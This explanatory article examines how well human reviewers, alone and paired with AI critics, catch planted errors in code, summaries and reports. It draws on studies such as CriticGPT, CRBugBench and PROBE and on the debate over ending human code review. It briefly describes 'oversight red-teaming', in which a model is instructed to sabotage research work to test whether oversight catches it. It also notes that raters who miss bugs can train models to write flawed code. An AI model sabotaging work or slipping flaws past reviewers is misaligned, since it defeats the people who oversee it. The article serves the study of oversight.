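# Testing the human reviewer and the AI model together with planted errors

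## What is measured when a person and a model are tested together

Many organisations that use AI models rely on a person to check the output before anyone acts on it. Programmers read code that a model wrote, physicians read its suggested diagnoses, and caseworkers go through the files it has flagged. A test with planted errors measures how well this check works. The testers put known flaws into the work, give it to the reviewer, and count how many the reviewer marks and how many get through. They are scoring the human-AI pair, which is a person and one or more models whose joint output people use.

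Such tests are scarce compared with tests of models alone. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI in investigations that use public sources, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible use in that field. Research on oversight in general has a similar gap. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most of it is either controlled studies with artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument.

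### Red-teaming a model

Developers more often look for flaws by red-teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army took up in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines the modern practice as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* adds that dedicated teams usually do this with adversarial methods. With language models, red-teaming mostly means writing prompts meant to elicit harmful output, and *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) still uses the term in that sense.

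*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack algorithms consistently extract harmful behaviour from frontier systems, although red teams also overlook vulnerabilities. A successful attack shows that someone can trigger a flaw, but not how often the flaw appears when people use the model honestly. It also does not show whether the person checking the model's output in a hospital or a software firm would notice the problem, because the humans in a red-team exercise act as attackers rather than safeguards.

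Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, write down the missing step. Suppose the model makes an error with probability *p*, and the reviewer detects and corrects an error with probability *q*. The final output is wrong only if the model errs and the reviewer misses it, which happens with probability *p* × (1 − *q*). Running a model on a representative set of tasks gives an estimate of *p*. Red-teaming does not give even that, since the team picks its inputs to cause failure. Neither exercise yields *q*. (The formula also leaves out the damage a reviewer does by "correcting" something that was right.)

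Two large experiments suggest that testers can't estimate the pair's score from the model's score alone, because people don't add or subtract a fairly constant amount. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) put 396 questions from a standard multiple-choice benchmark to two models directly, then had paid participants answer them while chatting with the same models. The stronger model beat the weaker by an average of 25 percentage points when the models worked alone. With users involved, the gap was 9 points when people went straight to the model and 5 when they tried the question first. Across questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy alone and the accuracy of users working with it was only about 0.45.

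The other experiment found a larger drop. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%, worse than a control group using its usual methods. Part of the drop came from users describing the case incompletely. But the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, and many users left it out of their answer.

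Both experiments used models from 2024, which are now well behind the best, and the participants were asking for help rather than reviewing finished work. So neither experiment gives a catch rate. But both give good reason to doubt any estimate of how well a person and a model perform together that is calculated from the model's score.

### Three arrangements

Studies of "human oversight" give people quite different roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer, where the work happens, from an oversight layer, where people monitor the work and step in. The task layer may include a human worker, the oversight layer may include supporting technology, and one person can have a role in both layers.

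In the simplest arrangement, a model does the work and a person checks it. For example, a model labels a batch of records, and an annotator accepts or changes each label. The flaws come from the model, and the reviewer has only their own knowledge and the source material to check the work against.

A person can also check work, which can include work done by people, with the help of a critic model that points out possible flaws. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the main US food-benefit programme, with an AI system flagging possible payment errors and a reviewer correcting them. The simulation assumes that the system flags 80% of the errors it could detect, that 80% of flags are real, and that the reviewer corrects 80% of the real ones. Of 100 detectable errors, 80 are flagged and 64 are corrected, while 20 false flags take up the reviewer's time.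 If the reviewer also reads unflagged files and corrects, for illustration, 30% of the errors there, the total rises to 70. Ordinary review matters more when the critic is weak. When the system flagged only 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target error rate by checking flags alone, compared with 25 when they also kept up ordinary review.

Finally, one model may do the work, another criticise it, and a person decide. For example, a coding agent writes a change, a reviewing model comments on it, and a developer accepts or refuses it. The developer has two machine opinions to weigh, and both models may miss the same errors. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied question-answering teams that could consult AI. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team passed up correct advice 64.5% of the time. A critic that approves flawed code could plausibly reassure a developer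 in the same way.

If a person and a critic model together catch 60% of the planted errors, the result is hard to interpret without knowing which of them found the errors. The critic may have found most of them, with the person only agreeing. To separate their contributions, testers need a comparison group that reviews the same work without the critic.

### Planted errors and the rates they give

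A planted error is a flaw that testers put into the work on purpose, so they know where it is and what it is. A natural error is one that arose in ordinary work. Nobody has a full list of the natural errors, so a reviewer who reports 12 flaws in a batch of files may have found all of them or a tenth. Finding out would take a second, better reviewer, who would also miss some. Testers do have a full list of the planted errors, so they can tell what share of those a reviewer found.

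In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 published psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Without planting, nobody would have known that those seven existed. But Litvak notes that it is unknown how the planted errors compare with the errors in real papers, and the same uncertainty applies to every study that plants errors. A catch rate for planted errors applies to natural ones only to the extent that the two are equally hard to detect.

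The catch rate is the share of flawed items, or of individual flaws, that the reviewer or the human-model pair detects. The rate depends on which is counted. If a report contains five flaws and the reviewer finds one, the reviewer has caught the flawed item but only a fifth of its flaws.

A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, so testers also need the false alarm rate, the share of sound items that the reviewer or pair wrongly flags. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the best system may have wrongly flagged many sound items along with its 71 catches. Signal detection theory combines the two rates to separate a reviewer's skill from their readiness to object.

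Prevalence, the share of reviewed items that contain a flaw, affects both the arithmetic and reviewers' behaviour. Human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies this finding to the checking of AI output. Testers like to plant many errors in few items to get a usable number quickly, but a reviewer who encounters a flaw in every third item may be far more alert than the same reviewer at work, where one item in a hundred has a flaw.

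Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) quote an older description in which people treat the output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They also mention the opposite failure, in which people overrule a machine that was right.

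Which failure dominates seems to depend on the setting. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items where the model was right and did not significantly change it where the model was wrong. That result comes from 122 low-confidence items, where a human check would be most useful, and participants who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI misled teams far less often, in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Those teams missed 3.9% of their chances to take correct advice.

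A reviewer can also catch a flaw without preventing its effects. Sterz and colleagues require causal power, the ability to change what happens, as one condition for effective oversight. If nobody acts on a reviewer's objections, the reviewer could score perfectly on planted errors without preventing any harm from real ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a model produces 1,000 items, of which 20 are flawed, a prevalence of 2%. A reviewer who catches 60% of the flawed items and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones will catch 12 flawed items, let 8 through, and reject 49 of the 980 sound items.

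Now the organisation switches to a better model, which produces only 10 flawed items in 1,000. The reviewer has grown used to good output and catches 20% of the flaws, so 8 get through, the same number as before.

| Per 1,000 items | Old model, catch rate 60% | Better model, catch rate 20% | Better model, catch rate still 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed items | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Flaws caught | 12 | 2 | 6 |
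| Flaws let through | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Sound items rejected, at 5% | 49 | about 50 | about 50 |

A test of the model alone would correctly show that errors had halved, but the people who rely on the output would see no improvement. If the reviewer had kept catching flaws at the old rate, only 4 would have passed.

With the old model, the reviewer rejects 61 items, and 49 of those, about four in five, are false alarms. If every wrong decision counts equally, the pair gets 57 items wrong out of 1,000, an accuracy of 94.3%. The deference baseline, the score for always accepting the model's answer, is 98%, so on plain accuracy it beats the diligent reviewer. Whether the reviewer is worth having then depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Twelve catches are well worth 49 false alarms if a missed flaw is a wrong drug dose and a false alarm is five minutes of rechecking, but they may not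 be if the flaws are spelling mistakes in internal memos.

The fall from 60% to 20% is an assumption, chosen to exactly cancel the gain from the better model, though there are reasons to expect some fall. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that keeping reviewers vigilant costs more as the model gets more reliable, since reviewers spend their effort on output that is nearly always correct. Yin and colleagues prove a general version. If pay depends linearly on accuracy, the least an employer must pay to sustain a given level of effort grows in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the model's error rate, so halving *p* doubles the payment. Under more sophisticated pay rules based on accuracy, the required payment still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

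They propose planting errors as a remedy. The employer forces the model to give a wrong answer on a small random share of tasks, which they call sentinel tasks, and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one the reviewer gets right. The reward for effort then depends on the share of sentinel tasks and the size of the bonus, no longer on how often the model fails by itself.

These results concern ideal reviewers who weigh only pay against effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an older field experiment with actual people, in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés, some with algorithmic recommendations and some without. The algorithm had three versions, with accuracies of roughly 99%, 85% and 75%, according to Harvard's D3 Institute. Recruiters with the better recommendations judged applications less accurately and spent less time and effort than those with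 worse ones, according to the abstract published by Innovation Growth Lab. So a person and a model together can become less accurate as the model improves. One recruiting experiment can't establish how far this holds for today's language models, or for physicians or programmers with more at stake.

### Should tests go beyond the model?

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has become too narrow. By their account, red teaming began as a way to question a plan and its assumptions before anyone committed to it, but AI companies now mostly attack a finished model. Many failures come from the way models, users and surroundings interact, and attacking the model alone cannot reveal them. They propose keeping model-level red teaming and adding a system-level kind that runs from the first idea for a product to its retirement. At the design stage, for example, the red team should ask how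 users might come to rely on the system too much and whether the planned oversight would work in practice.

Planted errors can help answer that last question with a number, though they cover only a small part of what these authors want examined. Their paper offers an argument and a framework, but no experiment showing that system-level red teaming finds more problems. They concede that practices from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI and that much of the tooling does not exist yet.

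The disagreement is partly about what "red-teaming" means. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* treats it as a single phase of a broader process, and CISA's *AI Red Teaming* treats it as a subset of testing and evaluation. On that view, a red team is not at fault for leaving out the reviewer, but someone still has to test the reviewer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests "oversight red-teaming", in which a model follows instructions to sabotage research work and the score is the percentage of its attempts that the organisation's oversight catches. By the paper's own account, this score does not quite measure the oversight achieved in real work.

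A good argument for model-only tests is that they are practical. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* that fixed questions and single answers make results easier to compare, aggregate and repeat, and they warn against turning every evaluation into an expensive simulation. Some automated benchmarks are also deterministic, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out, so a second laboratory can reproduce the score. Human reviewers, by contrast, get tired, learn, and can't review the same planted error twice as if it were new.

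*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) calls for the field to score human-AI teams, but accepts that recruiting people and getting ethics approval is far slower and more expensive than running a dataset. The cost varies a good deal. Chang and colleagues paid their participants 5 dollars each plus 10 cents per correct answer, which for the 650 people in the main study comes to 3,250 dollars before bonuses. A study with radiologists would cost many times that. Agents that act over many steps are even harder to test, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that most organisations that deploy them lack the means to test their behaviour comprehensively.

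An obvious way to save resources is to simulate the person with another model. Chang and colleagues predicted user accuracy better after training a simulator on conversations from their own study. But when Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated users, the simulated users did better, and their results correlated only weakly with the human results. Kulveit and colleagues accordingly propose three tiers: model-only benchmarks for basic screening, simulated or simplified team tests while a design is still changing, and tests with real participants for systems close to deployment.

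That division seems right, and accepting it means accepting much of the case for model-only testing. A developer who is ranking models or checking each new version needs a cheap, repeatable estimate of *p*. But that estimate doesn't help a hospital that wants to know how many wrong doses will get past its pharmacists, and a safety case that names a human reviewer as a safeguard needs evidence about *q*.

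## Planted bugs in code review

On most software teams, code changes go through code review, in which a colleague reads a programmer's change, comments on it and asks for corrections before the team merges it into the main version. Code review is a convenient place to plant errors because someone who inserts a bug can usually run the program and show that it fails. This makes the bug harder to dispute than a flaw in an essay or a diagnosis.

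### CriticGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on paid contractors' ratings of its answers. If a contractor overlooked a bug and gave the code a good rating, training would push the model to write more buggy code. To help the contractors, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4, to comment on flaws in code. They present the work in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) as scalable oversight, research on helping people judge the work of models that know more than they do.

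Contractors planted the bugs by adding subtle mistakes to code that ChatGPT had written. For each mistake, they wrote the comment they would have left if they had caught it in review. They also ran an existing critic model on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this last rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to find and, if anything, biased the test against the models.

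Other contractors then reviewed the code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per item. They could run the code and look things up. Some wrote their critique from scratch. Others received a form prefilled with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. This group often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but added new ones less often.

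Finally, contractors rated the critiques, four at a time for the same piece of code, without knowing who or what had written each. They saw the description of the known bug and scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned that bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs. Nobody rated their own work. The known bug made the ratings more reliable, since raters agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned a particular bug than on whether it was good overall.

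The human reviewers caught far fewer of the planted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues chart the catch rates but don't give percentages in the text. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think people caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote fewer comments, then because they lacked specific knowledge, such as of particular libraries, and then because some bugs were very hard.

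The results for teams come from a different set of bugs, natural errors in ChatGPT's code that an earlier contractor had caught without help. On this set, people with CriticGPT wrote considerably more comprehensive critiques than people without it, and raters preferred the team's critique 60.4% of the time. But the teams' critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's alone, even though these were bugs a person could find.

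The people did reduce false claims. Unaided contractors made the fewest, ordinary ChatGPT made the most, and the teams fell between the contractors and CriticGPT. A critic can nearly always catch more bugs by making more comments, but it will also make more false claims. McAleese and colleagues could lengthen or shorten CriticGPT's critiques by changing how much its selection rule rewarded each extra comment, and the longer critiques found more real bugs but also reported more imaginary ones. No setting made the model as comprehensive as the teams at the same rate of false claims. The importance of this advantage depends on how much harm a false claim does, and McAleese and colleagues did not know the right balance between finding bugs and avoiding false claims for training ChatGPT.

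McAleese and colleagues also ran a test in which contractors made a decision instead of writing a critique. The contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one correct and one not, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Comments from an early critic model did not significantly help them. The researchers suspect the reason was an imbalance of effort, since they had sampled many solutions to find such difficult pairs, while the critic had one attempt at each.

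The CriticGPT paper lists its use of short code snippets, with no other files to consult, as a limitation. The planted bugs were also harder to spot and more severe on average than natural ones. This difference affected both the score and CriticGPT itself, which learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Because both test sets contained only code with known bugs, the study gives no false alarm rate for sound code.

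A smaller experiment from the same year, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), did plant errors and compare reviewers with and without a model. 29 developers carried out 72 reviews across six projects with planted quality issues, and some started from a review written by ChatGPT. Those reviewers found more low-severity issues, which was the only significant difference. With 72 reviews, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain on serious bugs, but it showed no sign of one.

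OpenAI later judged CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe its successor, which can search the whole codebase and run programs. They deliberately let it miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. By their formula, a comment is worth making if the chance that it is right, times the harm it would prevent, exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm. Suppose a missed bug wastes 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. Then a comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right.

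Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This shows that many comments were useful, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer and the author both missed.

### Review agents in 2026

Models have improved a great deal since CriticGPT. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents, which are language models that can open files, search code and run commands while they review. In a "lights-off" factory, AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision.

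The CRBugBench benchmark uses natural bugs whose locations are known, so testers can score it much as they would score planted ones. It contains 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. In 500 of them, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the merge and the author dealt with it. In the other 500, the bug got through, somebody reported it later, and the researchers traced the fix back to the change that introduced the bug. The agent gets the code as it stood at the time, with no hint that anything is wrong, and writes a ranked list of findings. Three language models then vote on whether any of the top five findings matches the known bug.

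The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of the bugs they found only after it. The average of the two is 71.9%, up from 47.7% for a model five months older. A review cost about three dollars and took about ten minutes.

Every change in the benchmark contains a bug, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested both correct and faulty changes in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They asked the newer Claude 5.5 models to accept or reject 90 changes to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the tests normally used to grade them, but the researchers labelled 55 as wrong. The most accurate setting rejected 30 of the 55 wrong changes, a catch rate of 55%, and 2 of the 35 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 6%. However, for 32 of the wrong changes, the original request may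 not have required the behaviour that stricter tests checked, so some of the apparent misses may have been sound judgments.

Agents are much better at finding bugs that are visible in the change itself. In CRBugBench, the odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for these bugs as for those that required knowledge of the project, other files or a running program. Yang and colleagues also built 800 tasks from a large company's private code, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the change, and the agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on those tasks.

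*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a similar pattern with planted bugs, though on a tiny scale. Claude caught all five textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. Four AI reviewers caught five bugs that required domain knowledge at rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model family.

### How far the misses overlap

Yang and colleagues also report 50% for people alone and 82.1% for people and the best agent combined. They calculated both figures from the benchmark, without observing a developer and an agent review these changes together.

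The human rate of 50% follows from the choice of tasks. By definition, reviewers had caught all 500 pre-merge bugs and none of the 500 post-merge bugs. If the researchers had chosen 800 pre-merge and 200 post-merge bugs, the human rate would have been 80%. Yang and colleagues note that they found the two kinds in nearly equal numbers, 49.7% and 50.3%, when collecting their data, and that other projects may differ. Bugs that nobody has noticed yet are in neither group.

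The published percentages are enough to fill in the whole table for the best agent.

| Of 1,000 bugs | Agent caught | Agent missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People caught | 398 | 102 | 500 |
| People missed | 321 | 179 | 500 |
| Total | 719 | 281 | 1,000 |

The combined figure counts every bug caught by people, the agent or both, which is 500 + 321 = 821. The agent's 79.6% on the pre-merge bugs doesn't change the total, because people had already caught all of those.

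A tester who had only the two separate rates might have assumed that people and the agent miss bugs independently. People miss 50% and the agent misses 28.1%, so both would miss 0.5 × 0.281, or about 14%, and together they would catch about 86%. In fact both missed 17.9%. The gap arises because the agent did worse on the bugs that had got past people, missing 35.8% of them compared with 20.4% of the bugs people had caught. In general:

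combined catch rate = 1 − P(person misses) × P(agent misses, given that the person missed)

Testers need the last term, and they can't get it from a model's overall score. With rates of 50% and 71.9%, the combined rate could be anywhere from 71.9%, if the agent caught everything that people caught, to 100%, if each caught whatever the other missed.

We should expect some overlap, since a bug that survives one careful reading is probably harder than average for any reader. The way bugs are recorded may add to the overlap. A reviewer who comments on a pre-merge bug is looking at the code, while a user who reports a post-merge bug may describe only the symptom, which could be harder to match to an agent's finding. The benchmark can't separate these explanations.

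A real pair could fall short of 82.1% because the calculation assumes that reviewers still catch everything they caught alone, accept every correct finding from the agent, and aren't distracted by the wrong ones. Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's comments seldom added their own, which suggests that a ready-made list can replace a reviewer's own search as well as support it. A pair could also do better than 82.1% if a comment from the agent led the person to a bug that neither would have found alone.

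### Agents and maintainers find different bugs

In CRBugBench, the agent reviews one change that is known to contain a bug. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) instead asked agents to search an entire project for bugs. It took 20 open-source projects as they stood in January 2025 and collected the 2,457 bugs already present that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. It then counted how many of these the agents reported.

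The best run found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed, and at most 8.1% of the bugs reported in any run matched one of those fixes. Yet most of the other reports seem to have been correct. A panel of language models confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings it checked, and a human grader agreed with the panel on 93% of the cases where both reached a verdict. Many repairs have not been made yet, so even if a model perfectly predicted what maintainers would fix over the next five to ten years, only an estimated 26% to 47% of its reports would match an existing fix.

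The types of bug also differed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing branches for inputs the code was supposed to handle made up 7.7% of the agents' findings and 18.0% of the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers also fixed more bugs that show up only in a particular environment or when someone views the output on a screen.

Within a given type of bug, the findings from repeated runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Other models also tended to find the same bugs as Luna. When all nine of the Luna runs that Paina and colleagues compared found a bug, another model found it 87% of the time, compared with 5% when none of the nine had. So adding a second model may catch fewer new bugs than its own catch rate would suggest.

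Maintainers often learn of a bug because software fails in use, so PROBE compares agents with everything that leads to a repair, including complaints from users. A person reading the code might also have missed the bugs that the agents missed. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compares a model with human reviewers more directly, though it uses the much older ChatGPT-4. Across 240 changes, the model raised only 10% of the quality issues that human reviewers had raised, but about 40% of its additional comments pointed to real issues that the reviewers had not mentioned.

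The choice of planted bugs can therefore affect which reviewers appear to perform well. A set full of wrong comparison signs would make the agents look better than they are, while a set full of unhandled inputs might not. A model that generates the bugs might also produce more of the kinds that models notice, though none of these studies tested that.

### The case for ending human review

However well people catch bugs, they may not have time to review all the code that agents now write. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites figures from Meta, where the average code change more than doubled in length in a year and each developer submitted 51% more changes, while the share that reviewers looked at within 24 hours fell.

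*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who answered, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. More than half found large changes hard to review, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but the answers describe conditions unlike those of the OpenAI contractors, who had most of an hour for a snippet.

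In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) concludes that agents should take over reviewing code. Code review is meant to find defects, enforce a common style, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of changes, and Monperrus contends that agents can serve each of these purposes more cheaply and at greater volume. Monperrus considers it a dead end to have agents write code and people approve it, for two reasons. The first is that people can't keep pace, and because thorough reading takes so much effort, they will approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. The second is that the benefit of human review shrinks as agents improve, while the hours and delay it involves stay the same. Monperrus would have an independent agent approve most changes and would call in people when the agent is unsure or the stakes are high.

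The paper presents no new experiment, but CRBugBench allows a rough check of its claim about shrinking benefits. With the best agent, human reviewers add the 102 bugs that only they caught, or 10.2 percentage points. With the model from five months earlier, which found 59.1% of the pre-merge bugs, they would have added 20.5 points. The human contribution halved in those five months, as Monperrus would predict. Human reviewers still added one bug in ten, and this was on open-source code, where agents do better than on a company's private code.

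The claim that people only rubber-stamp agents' code has weaker support. The source Monperrus cites for it dates from 2015, well before agents wrote code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 52% of developers said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents generate. Developers may well overstate how carefully they review, and planting bugs in their ordinary work would show by how much.

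Monperrus accepts that agents can miss defects silently, and that a model may overlook in review the same mistakes it tends to make when writing. To address this, Monperrus proposes that several agents, possibly based on different models, agree before a change goes through. The evidence for this is modest so far. When Yang and colleagues merged the reviews of three different models, the catch rate rose by about 2.5 points over a single agent, at about three and a half times the cost. The gain may be small because models tend to notice the same bugs, as PROBE found. Letting any one agent block a change might catch more bugs than a merged review does, but it would also add together the agents' false alarms.

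Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, rejects the starting point of Monperrus's argument, which divides the reviewer's job into functions, shows that a machine can perform each one, and concludes that the reviewer is redundant. According to Allspaw, this leaves out what people contribute by combining those functions and adapting to circumstances. For example, when an experienced engineer can't understand a change, the confusion is a finding, because colleagues will have to maintain that code. Reviewers also ask whether the change should exist at all. They know things that may not appear in the code, such as that the service failed last Tuesday or that the legal department has forbidden a certain record. They also read differently when they will be accountable for the result.

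Allspaw gives examples but no measurements, and a catch rate would not capture most of these contributions. One claim that can be tested is that people notice what is missing while models mostly review what is there. Two results fit this claim. Missing-branch bugs were underrepresented among the agents' findings in PROBE, and the seven planted errors that every system missed in Litvak's test of AI peer review were all omissions. But the agents in PROBE reported more missing state resets than maintainers fixed, so they can notice some kinds of omission.

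Monperrus answers some of this by arguing that teams should judge a system's architecture in design documents and dedicated reviews, and handle ethical questions in the requirements and in monitoring after release, because reviewers of individual changes mostly comment on surface matters anyway. That is a fair criticism of how many teams work. Allspaw replies that code review is often the last moment, and sometimes the only one, when anybody can be expected to ask whether a change is necessary. Before removing code review, a team would have to create another such moment.

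The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code where the law requires a named person. Yang and colleagues consider unsupervised operation justified only for narrow changes with minor consequences, and would leave the final decision on anything important to an accountable person. Osmani, who had advised developers to check every line two years earlier, argues in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) that every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that agents can do much of the reading.

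The size of the routine category is still disputed, as is who should assign changes to it. Monperrus puts the vast majority of changes there, including bug fixes, and relies partly on the agent to report when it is unsure. But in CRBugBench, bug fixes were among the changes agents reviewed worst, and the odds that an agent detected a bug in them were about half the odds for new features. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because it was described as working in both a code comment and the author's description. An agent that is confident in such a mistake will not call for a human reviewer, so a team that relies on those calls also needs to know how often its agents miss bugs this way.

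## Misleading summaries and intelligence reports

Summaries are harder to use in these tests than code is, because nobody can run a summary to prove that a flaw is real. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a missing detail matters, or whether a sentence distorts the text or just simplifies it. Planting the flaw settles part of this disagreement in advance.

### Summaries written to mislead

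OpenAI ran such a test two years before CriticGPT. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries and tested whether its criticisms helped paid contractors find flaws. Each summary answered a narrow request about a text, such as to describe a story's setting. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. For this experiment the researchers picked longer texts, of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, to give the critic more chance to help.

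For each request, one contractor wrote an honest summary and a misleading one. The misleading summary was supposed to be clearly wrong, but in a way that would take readers a long time to notice. Some misleading summaries contradicted a passage that was hard to find, or something the text only implied. Others left out an important detail that a reader could easily overlook. The contractor also wrote down the criticism that the misleading summary deserved. There was usually only one, because the flaw was supposed to be hard to spot.

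Six contractors who had not seen the text then looked for flaws. Three worked alone and three had the critic's help. Within each group of three, one person reviewed the honest summary, one the misleading summary, and one a summary written by the model. They had no time limit and had to list every flaw they could think of, reading only as much of the text as they needed. Those with help saw up to eight of the model's criticisms, ranked by the model's estimate of their usefulness, and could click to copy any of them into their list.

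Finally, the writer of the misleading summary read each reviewer's list of criticisms and decided whether it included the intended flaw. Other criticisms did not count as finding that flaw, but the writer also judged whether each of them was valid.

Reviewers working alone found the intended flaw 27% of the time, and those with the critic found it 45% of the time, each with a standard error of 5 points. The paper's introduction describes this as a 50% increase, but going from 27% to 45% is an increase of two thirds. If the two errors are independent, the 18-point gap is about two and a half times its own standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Reviewers with the critic still missed more than half of the planted flaws, in a task that took them about ten minutes at most.

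On the model's own summaries, reviewers with the critic listed at least one flaw 78% of the time, compared with 54% for reviewers working alone, and gave lower marks. They might have found more real flaws, or accepted bad criticisms because a model suggested them. The planted flaws helped to settle this question. For the misleading summaries, the writers judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted reviewers', so the additional criticisms seem to have been about as sound as the rest.

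But assisted reviewers also made more invalid criticisms, because they made more criticisms overall. They produced 0.96 valid criticisms per misleading summary, compared with 0.62 for reviewers working alone. These figures and the percentages above imply that invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. An organisation that has to investigate every criticism would notice the extra work. These figures don't give a false alarm rate for sound summaries, since every summary in this comparison had a flaw.

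Most of the assisted reviewers' criticisms came directly from the model, and the reviewers edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. Saunders and colleagues did not test the model alone, so their experiment can't show how much the reviewers added. With CriticGPT, a later model that critiques code, adding a human reviewer improved precision but not coverage.

A reader can also use only the flaws that the critic describes. To see how much the critic left out, Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of picking the better of two summaries. One used the model's estimate of whether each summary had a flaw, and the other used a person's judgement of how serious the model's written criticism was. The estimates picked better summaries than the criticisms did, and larger models did not close the gap. The model therefore seemed to have information about flaws that it left out of its criticisms. Some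 of that information may have been of little use, since the model could have recognised a careless contractor's writing style without identifying any particular mistake.

The percentages are out of date, since the critic was a 2022 model. It was also trained on criticisms from the same pool of contractors that it later helped. The experiment measured how well people list flaws, which is only part of judging a text. For an intelligence report, the choice people make after reading it matters most. The researchers had first tried having people choose between summaries with the model's help, but found that task harder to work with.

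### Evidence from intelligence work

An intelligence analyst also starts with a question, reads sources and condenses them into a short answer. But the person who asked usually wants a judgment about what probably happened or what will happen next, and the sources may be mistaken or meant to deceive.

The CIA plans to give analysts AI "coworkers" that would help them draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, described the plan in April 2026, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. He said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Humans would still be "looped into the process", in Government Executive's words, but that is a looser commitment than requiring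 an analyst to check and sign every judgment.

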